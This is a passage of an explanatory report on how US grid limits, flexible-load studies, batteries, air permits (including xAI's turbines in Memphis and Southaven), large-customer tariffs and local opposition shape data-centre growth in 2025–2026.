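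PJM's need for load cuts depends heavily on its demand forecasts. Its July 2026 capacity auction fell 6.8 GW short at the maximum price, and new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW. PJM planned a special purchase to fill the gap. Utilities then lowered their demand forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 0.63 GW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

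A state can impose the kind of rule that FERC wouldn't let PJM adopt. Texas did so in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which covers customers of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that allows their supply to be cut in emergencies that call for rolling blackouts.

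### How much room the Duke study found

Grids leave capacity idle outside their few peak hours. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much new demand could fit into that capacity if the new users cut their load during peak hours.

They took several years of hourly demand from 22 grid areas, which together cover 95% of American load, and added a constant new load to every hour. When the total went above the area's past seasonal peak, they cut the new load until it fitted. Let N be the new load, P the past peak and L the existing demand in a given hour. The share of its yearly energy that the new load gives up is

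share cut = sum over all hours of max(0, L + N − P) / (N × 8,760)

They then raised N until the share reached a chosen limit.

Suppose a grid that can supply a peak of 100 GW adds 5 GW of data centres. It can supply them in full while other demand stays below 95 GW. If other demand exceeds that level for 60 hours a year, by 2 GW on average, the data centres give up 120 of the 43,800 gigawatt-hours they would use at full load all year, or 0.27%.

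The study found room for the following amounts of new load across the 22 areas. The last column shows how long that room would last if data centres added 19 GW a year, the growth implied by S&P Global's forecast.

| Yearly energy given up | Equivalent hours at full load | Hours with some cut | Room for new load | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 85 | 76 GW | 4 |
| 0.5% | 44 | 177 | 98 GW | 5 |
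| 1% | 88 | 366 | 126 GW | 7 |

Most of the cuts are partial. In the 0.25% case, the new load's power is reduced by about a quarter on average during hours with cuts, and at least half remains available in nearly 90% of those hours. An average cut lasts 1.7 hours. Allowing four times as much lost energy makes room for only two-thirds more new load, because each extra gigawatt pushes demand above the old peak in more of the ordinary hours.

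These figures are upper limits. The study didn't model transmission lines within each area, so a site on a line that is already full might have to cut its load in many other hours. It also assumed that a grid able to meet its past seasonal peak could supply the same amount at other times in that season. Power plants often shut down for repairs in mild months, when demand is normally low, and data centres running all year would use some of the spare capacity that allows this. Flexible data centres also can't fix a shortage that a grid already has, though they can avoid making it worse.

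### What the cuts would cost

Leaving chips idle for a few hours a year is cheap compared with waiting for a connection. A finished 1 GW site costs its owner about $0.9 million an hour before electricity, so losing the equivalent of 22 hours at full load each year would cost about $20 million. Opening a month sooner would cover the cost of such cuts for 33 years.

Interruptions add to the loss because training jobs have to save their progress and restart. Cuts totalling 85 hours a year, at 1.7 hours each, would mean about 50 interruptions. If each one stopped the whole site for another half an hour, the lost time would roughly double to 47 hours, and the cost would still be only about $42 million.

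Averages also don't show what happens on the worst days, when a heat wave or winter storm could require every flexible data centre in the area to make long cuts at the same time, several days in a row. Companies could send customers' requests to another region, but only if it had spare chips and wasn't affected by the same weather.

Promises to customers are a bigger obstacle to cutting load than the cost of idle chips. A contract that guarantees 99.9% availability allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year. Customers' live requests generally can't wait, so the operator would pause research first. If research uses half the site's power and paused chips still draw 20% to 25% of their full power, pausing all research would cut the site's demand by about 38% to 40%. That is more than the average cut in the Duke study's 0.25% case, but less than the deepest cuts in that case. Sites that mainly serve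 customers would have less research to pause and would need batteries, generators or spare chips at other sites.

### A battery for a 1 GW site

A battery lets a data centre reduce its draw from the grid without stopping any chips. The size depends on how much power it has to replace and for how long:

battery capacity = power replaced × hours / share of capacity that reaches the site

If 90% of the battery's capacity reaches the site and the system costs an illustrative $250 per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site would need the following.

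| Power replaced | Duration | Battery capacity | Cost | Share of a $44 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 hours | 0.8 GWh | $0.2 billion | 0.5% |
| 100% | 4 hours | 4.4 GWh | $1.1 billion | 2.5% |
| 100% | 12 hours | 13.3 GWh | $3.3 billion | 8% |

The four-hour battery would pay for itself if it let the site open about two months sooner. The 12-hour battery would need to bring the opening forward by about five months. The four-hour battery could easily cover the average cut in the Duke study.

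The battery also has to recharge before the next cut. If the site draws 710 MW on average through a 1 GW connection, it has 290 MW left for charging and needs about 15 hours to fill the four-hour battery. That works when demand peaks once a day, but a winter storm with high demand in both the morning and the evening could leave too little time to recharge. The operator would then have to pause some of the chips or run generators.

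### Data centres that have reduced their power

In a field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips in a commercial data centre by 25% for three hours at times of peak demand, without batteries or changes to the hardware. The software slowed or paused jobs according to how much delay each could tolerate, and kept them within the agreed performance limits. "AI data centres as grid-interactive assets", published in Nature Energy in 2026, describes the trial.

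The result is encouraging because the cut was about as deep as the average one in the Duke study and lasted longer. But the test used only 256 chips. If they used as much power as H100s, the cluster drew about 0.4 MW, and a 1 GW site would draw some 2,700 times as much. The researchers also chose the mix of jobs, and a site mostly serving customers' live requests would have less work to postpone.

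Much larger cuts have happened by accident. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centres to move about 1.5 GW of demand to their backup systems, Mughees and colleagues report. A similar fault in July 2026 disconnected more than 3 GW, the largest such event on record. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage across the region until grid operators restored normal conditions. Data centres have equipment that can take gigawatts off the grid, but nobody had asked them to use it in these cases. Flexibility helps only if data centres reduce their power when the grid operator asks and return gradually.

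### Room in the wrong places

Accidents on this scale are possible because so many data centres share the same part of the grid. That concentration also makes the Duke study's national total less useful. S&P Global lists the areas that would have the most room for new loads if those loads cut their yearly energy use by 0.5%.

| Grid area | Room for flexible load |
|---|---|
| PJM | 18 GW |
| MISO, from Minnesota to Louisiana | 15 GW |
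| Texas (ERCOT) | 10 GW |
| SPP | 10 GW |
| Southern Company, in the Southeast | 8 GW |

These five areas account for 61 GW of the 98 GW. PJM has the most room for new load, but Northern Virginia's data centres alone had contracts for another 40 GW in 2025. Even if they eventually used only half of that, they would need more than the study found in all of PJM. In Texas, building a tenth of the data centres in the queue would require more than the room the study found there.

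The pressure on developers varies by region. New England has had few data centre proposals so far, while data centre capacity in MISO has grown 43% a year since 2020, the fastest of any region. In the Duke study, SPP has as much room for new load as Texas, and its new service lets flexible sites use that room. But most of the 80 GW of room outside PJM is too far away to help developers who insist on building in Northern Virginia.

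## Permits, electricity tariffs and local opposition

A developer that finds a grid with spare capacity still needs permission to build there. In the United States, local and state authorities grant most of the permits, so one county may approve a project that another has refused.

| Approval | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | A few months, or over a year if residents fight it |
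| Air permit for turbines and generators | Usually a state or local air agency | Months for a small source, up to a year by law for a large one |
| Water supply and discharge | Local utility and state agency | Usually months, longer where water is scarce |
| Environmental review | A federal agency if the project needs federal land, money or approval; some states have their own reviews | One to two years under federal deadlines |

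A developer can apply for most of these permits at the same time, and they usually take less time than the three to seven years that Rabobank estimates for a grid connection. They matter most when an authority refuses one, or when a site plans to generate its own power and so doesn't have to wait for a grid connection.

### How air permits work

*Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), from Illinois, California and other states, describes New Source Review, the federal permit programme for large new sources of pollution. A plant's owner needs a permit before construction starts. Where the air meets federal standards, the owner must install the best available pollution controls and show with a computer model that the plant won't push pollution over the limits. Where the air already fails the standards, the plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, and the owner must arrange cuts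 at other nearby sources that exceed the plant's own emissions.

A source counts as large if its potential emissions exceed a threshold, even if it emits less. Owners can avoid the stricter process by accepting an enforceable limit just below the threshold, which makes the site a "synthetic minor source", according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports that one Texas permit for the power company VoltaGrid allows 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where the threshold is 50. Environmental groups accuse developers of splitting or limiting projects to stay under such thresholds.

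Backup generators face separate limits. Federal rules let certain emergency engines run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. In the Duke study's mildest case, flexible data centres cut their load in 85 hours a year, so a site that relied on such engines could run out of permitted hours. The limit doesn't apply during federal emergency orders. In spring and summer 2026, the Department of Energy issued several orders that let grid operators make data centres switch to backup power as a last resort.

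### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its Memphis data centre in June 2024 and ran as many as 35 gas turbines there without an air permit. It first applied about six months later, according to E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. Officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days without one, Fortune (2025) reports. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway.

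In July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department issued xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The department said xAI had met all the requirements and that the turbines would have equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, according to the Tri-State Defender. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) describes opponents' objection that xAI was still running other turbines the permit didn't cover.

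The permit took roughly half a year to obtain. Waiting that long to start its chips would have cost xAI about $1 billion in lost computing, at nearly $200 million a month. The faster start also exposed neighbours to pollution. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods spiked after the turbines arrived.

xAI then built a second gas plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, according to a lawsuit by the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, described by Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

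Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's case against xAI, but a federal court ruled in October that it had no right to do so on its own. On October 30, the judge also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines weren't exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's view didn't bind the court. The case continues, and the NAACP is asking for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

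Fines of that size may not discourage other developers. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum fine would be about $3.4 million a day. After allowing for reserve capacity, 495 MW of turbines could supply perhaps 290 to 380 MW of load. Leaving that much finished computing capacity idle would cost $6 million to $8 million a day, based on Epoch AI's costs for a 1 GW site. An order to shut the turbines down would therefore deter developers much more than the fines.

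### Where federal air rules stand

The Trump administration has been loosening the rules for on-site power, but several of the changes were still only proposals in autumn 2026.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment | Under consideration in September, according to an environmental group |
| Allow more construction before an air permit | Proposed in May, not yet final on October 1 |
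| Drop federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller sources | Proposed |
| Exclude off-grid power plants from the Acid Rain Program | Guidance issued in July |
| Remove greenhouse gas limits on power plants | 2024 rules repealed, repeal of the rest proposed |

The change for temporary turbines would matter most to sites like Southaven. A January 2026 rule already excludes portable turbines, but the exclusion takes effect only if EPA adopts separate standards for them as mobile equipment. Harder reports that EPA acknowledged concerns about air quality where many temporary turbines run in one place.

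The EPA's May proposal would let developers clear land, pour foundations and put up some building shells while they wait for a permit. They still couldn't install turbines, and they would lose their investment if they were denied the permit, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). The proposal could save up to a year at a site that already has its turbines on order, but it would do little for a developer who faces a four-to-seven-year wait for turbines.

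The attorneys general argue that the law requires a permit before construction begins on any part of a large source of pollution. They also quote EPA's 1996 warning that companies with "equity in the ground" could compromise an agency's freedom to refuse a permit. The Memphis case offers some support for that warning, since officials there had to decide on turbines that were already powering a data centre.

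The EPA's proposal on public participation would leave public notice and comment for smaller emission sources to state and local regulators. PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026) reports that residents could find it harder to learn about planned data centres. A developer that kept its emissions just under the large-source threshold might then avoid both the strictest controls and a federally required comment period.

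The July guidance applies to plants not connected to the public grid (EPA, 2026). The greenhouse gas repeal removed standards based on carbon capture, and the trade group for investor-owned utilities supported it (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*). These changes make gas plants cheaper to run, but turbine manufacturing capacity still limits how many plants developers can build.

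### Who pays for the lines and power plants

State regulators generally set a utility's rates high enough to cover its costs and a return for investors. A large customer usually pays directly for equipment that only it uses, such as a substation. The utility spreads the cost of shared lines, and of any power plants it owns, across all its customers.

A new data centre can lower other people's bills under this system because it helps pay for the existing grid. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Berkeley Lab study which found that states with growing electricity use tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an unusually large share of electricity, often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

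Other customers' bills rise when a utility builds a lot for a data centre that then uses less power than it promised. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for one site and needs $100 million a year to recover the money. If the site pays in proportion to its use and reaches only half the load it requested, other customers have to cover the remaining $50 million a year, which is $50 per household if spread over a million households.

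Special tariffs for large customers shift this risk back to the developer. Ohio regulators approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, whether they use it or not. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including four years for the site to build up its load. In the example, the site would owe at least $85 million a year after those four years, and other customers would cover at most $15 million.

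The tariff was part of the rules that cut requests to AEP Ohio by about four-fifths. Most of the dropped requests were probably speculative, but the rules also make real projects more expensive. A site that used only half its contracted capacity would pay 1.7 times as much per unit for its grid connection as it would under a tariff based purely on use.

Some utilities also require collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee. Suppose a 1 GW site has to post $400 million, and tying up that money costs 8% a year. That $32 million is less than 0.4% of the annual cost of owning and running the site, so it would matter little to a hyperscaler. But a small developer that hasn't yet found a tenant may be unable to raise the $400 million, even if its project is sound.

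The tariffs leave some costs with other customers. If a line lasts 30 years and the data centre leaves after 12, the utility still has to recover about 60% of the original cost, unless another customer takes over the capacity. AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, so its tariff covers the lines but can't stop data centres from raising PJM's capacity prices. In March 2026, South Dakota's governor signed two laws with new requirements for large data centres to cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition.

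Taxpayers can also carry part of the cost. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and the research group Good Jobs First projects that the exemption's cost is approaching $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

### Refusals, moratoria and the November elections

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. That roughly matched all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but that these made up more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch had started tracking in that period.

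*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) counts projects that opponents only delayed, as well as those they stopped, as "blocked" in its headline figures. A project that opens six months late, or moves to the next county, could add as much to the total as one the developer abandons.

The public summary also gives the size of projects in dollars rather than gigawatts. At Epoch AI's construction cost per gigawatt, the $198 billion of projects affected in the half-year would be about 4.5 GW if the announced values include computing hardware, or 14 GW if they don't. S&P Global's forecast implies that American data centres add about 9.5 GW every six months. The disruption is large by comparison, though many of the affected projects wouldn't have opened for years.

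State legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first statewide moratorium.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Bloomberg found that only one town out of dozens had voted in favour of data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

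Places that hold such votes are likely to have strong opposition already, so the results exaggerate national opposition. But about 70% of Americans oppose data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll published in May.

Data centres were also an issue in state races, particularly in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called on her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end data centres' sales tax exemption. Transformer wrote afterwards that AI didn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the winners may not make a moratorium their first priority.

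### The arguments for speed and for limits

Developers argue that many delays don't protect anyone. Pouring a foundation causes little air pollution, yet under the current rules it may have to wait for the same permit as the turbines. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says faster construction and strong environmental safeguards are compatible. The White House says data centres bring economic growth and help the United States stay ahead of China in AI. Developers have also begun to fight refusals, with some success, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

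Residents reply that they get the noise, pollution and higher bills while most of the benefits go elsewhere. In Southaven, the NAACP says in its complaint that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and its lawyers gave a figure of over 5,000 tons in October. Actual emissions may be well below both figures. A public hearing before construction is often the residents' only chance to demand pollution controls, and a hearing helps them much less once the plant is running.

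Both sides have a good case on different parts of the permitting process. Letting developers pour foundations early does residents little harm if officials remain willing to refuse the permit. Exempting a 495 MW power plant because its turbines sit on trailers is much harder to defend. Grid delays worsen this conflict because developers who can't get a connection turn to gas turbines near people's homes.

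### Ireland and Singapore

Restrictions to protect the grid began earlier outside the United States. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin in about 2022. Those that already had contracts kept growing, and data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Growth in their electricity use slowed from about 20% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator decided that new sites could connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand.

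Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and began to accept them again in 2022, in small amounts and under strict efficiency rules. This protected Singapore's grid, but much of the demand moved to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Johor had almost no data centres in 2021 and within a few years was one of the largest markets in Southeast Asia.

Neither case shows what would happen if many places imposed limits at once. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that many jurisdictions around the world had moratoria in place by August 2026.

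### Whether restrictions reduce the total

So far, American restrictions seem to have moved and delayed data centres more than they have reduced the total. Utilities supplied more power to data centres in 2025 than S&P Global had expected, and most forecasts for 2030 have gone up since. Half of the capacity planned for 2026 could still open late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*), but shortages of equipment and power also cause delays, so local opposition doesn't explain all of them.

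Moving gets harder as more places refuse. Suppose each site has a chance q of refusal and a failed attempt costs a developer d months. If it keeps trying one site after another, the average delay is

d × q / (1 − q)

If each refusal delays a developer by 12 months, the average delay is three months when a fifth of counties refuse, a year when half do and four years when four-fifths do. Refusals in a minority of counties therefore have little effect on the national total. If the average delay reached four years, many developers would give up or build abroad.

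Developers can shorten the wait by applying in several places at once, but this adds to the duplicate requests that already inflate utilities' forecasts. Large sites also have fewer alternatives than small ones, because few places can supply a gigawatt. Texas is one of those places, so a moratorium there would probably reduce national growth for several years. When 40 towns each refuse a project, developers mostly build elsewhere.
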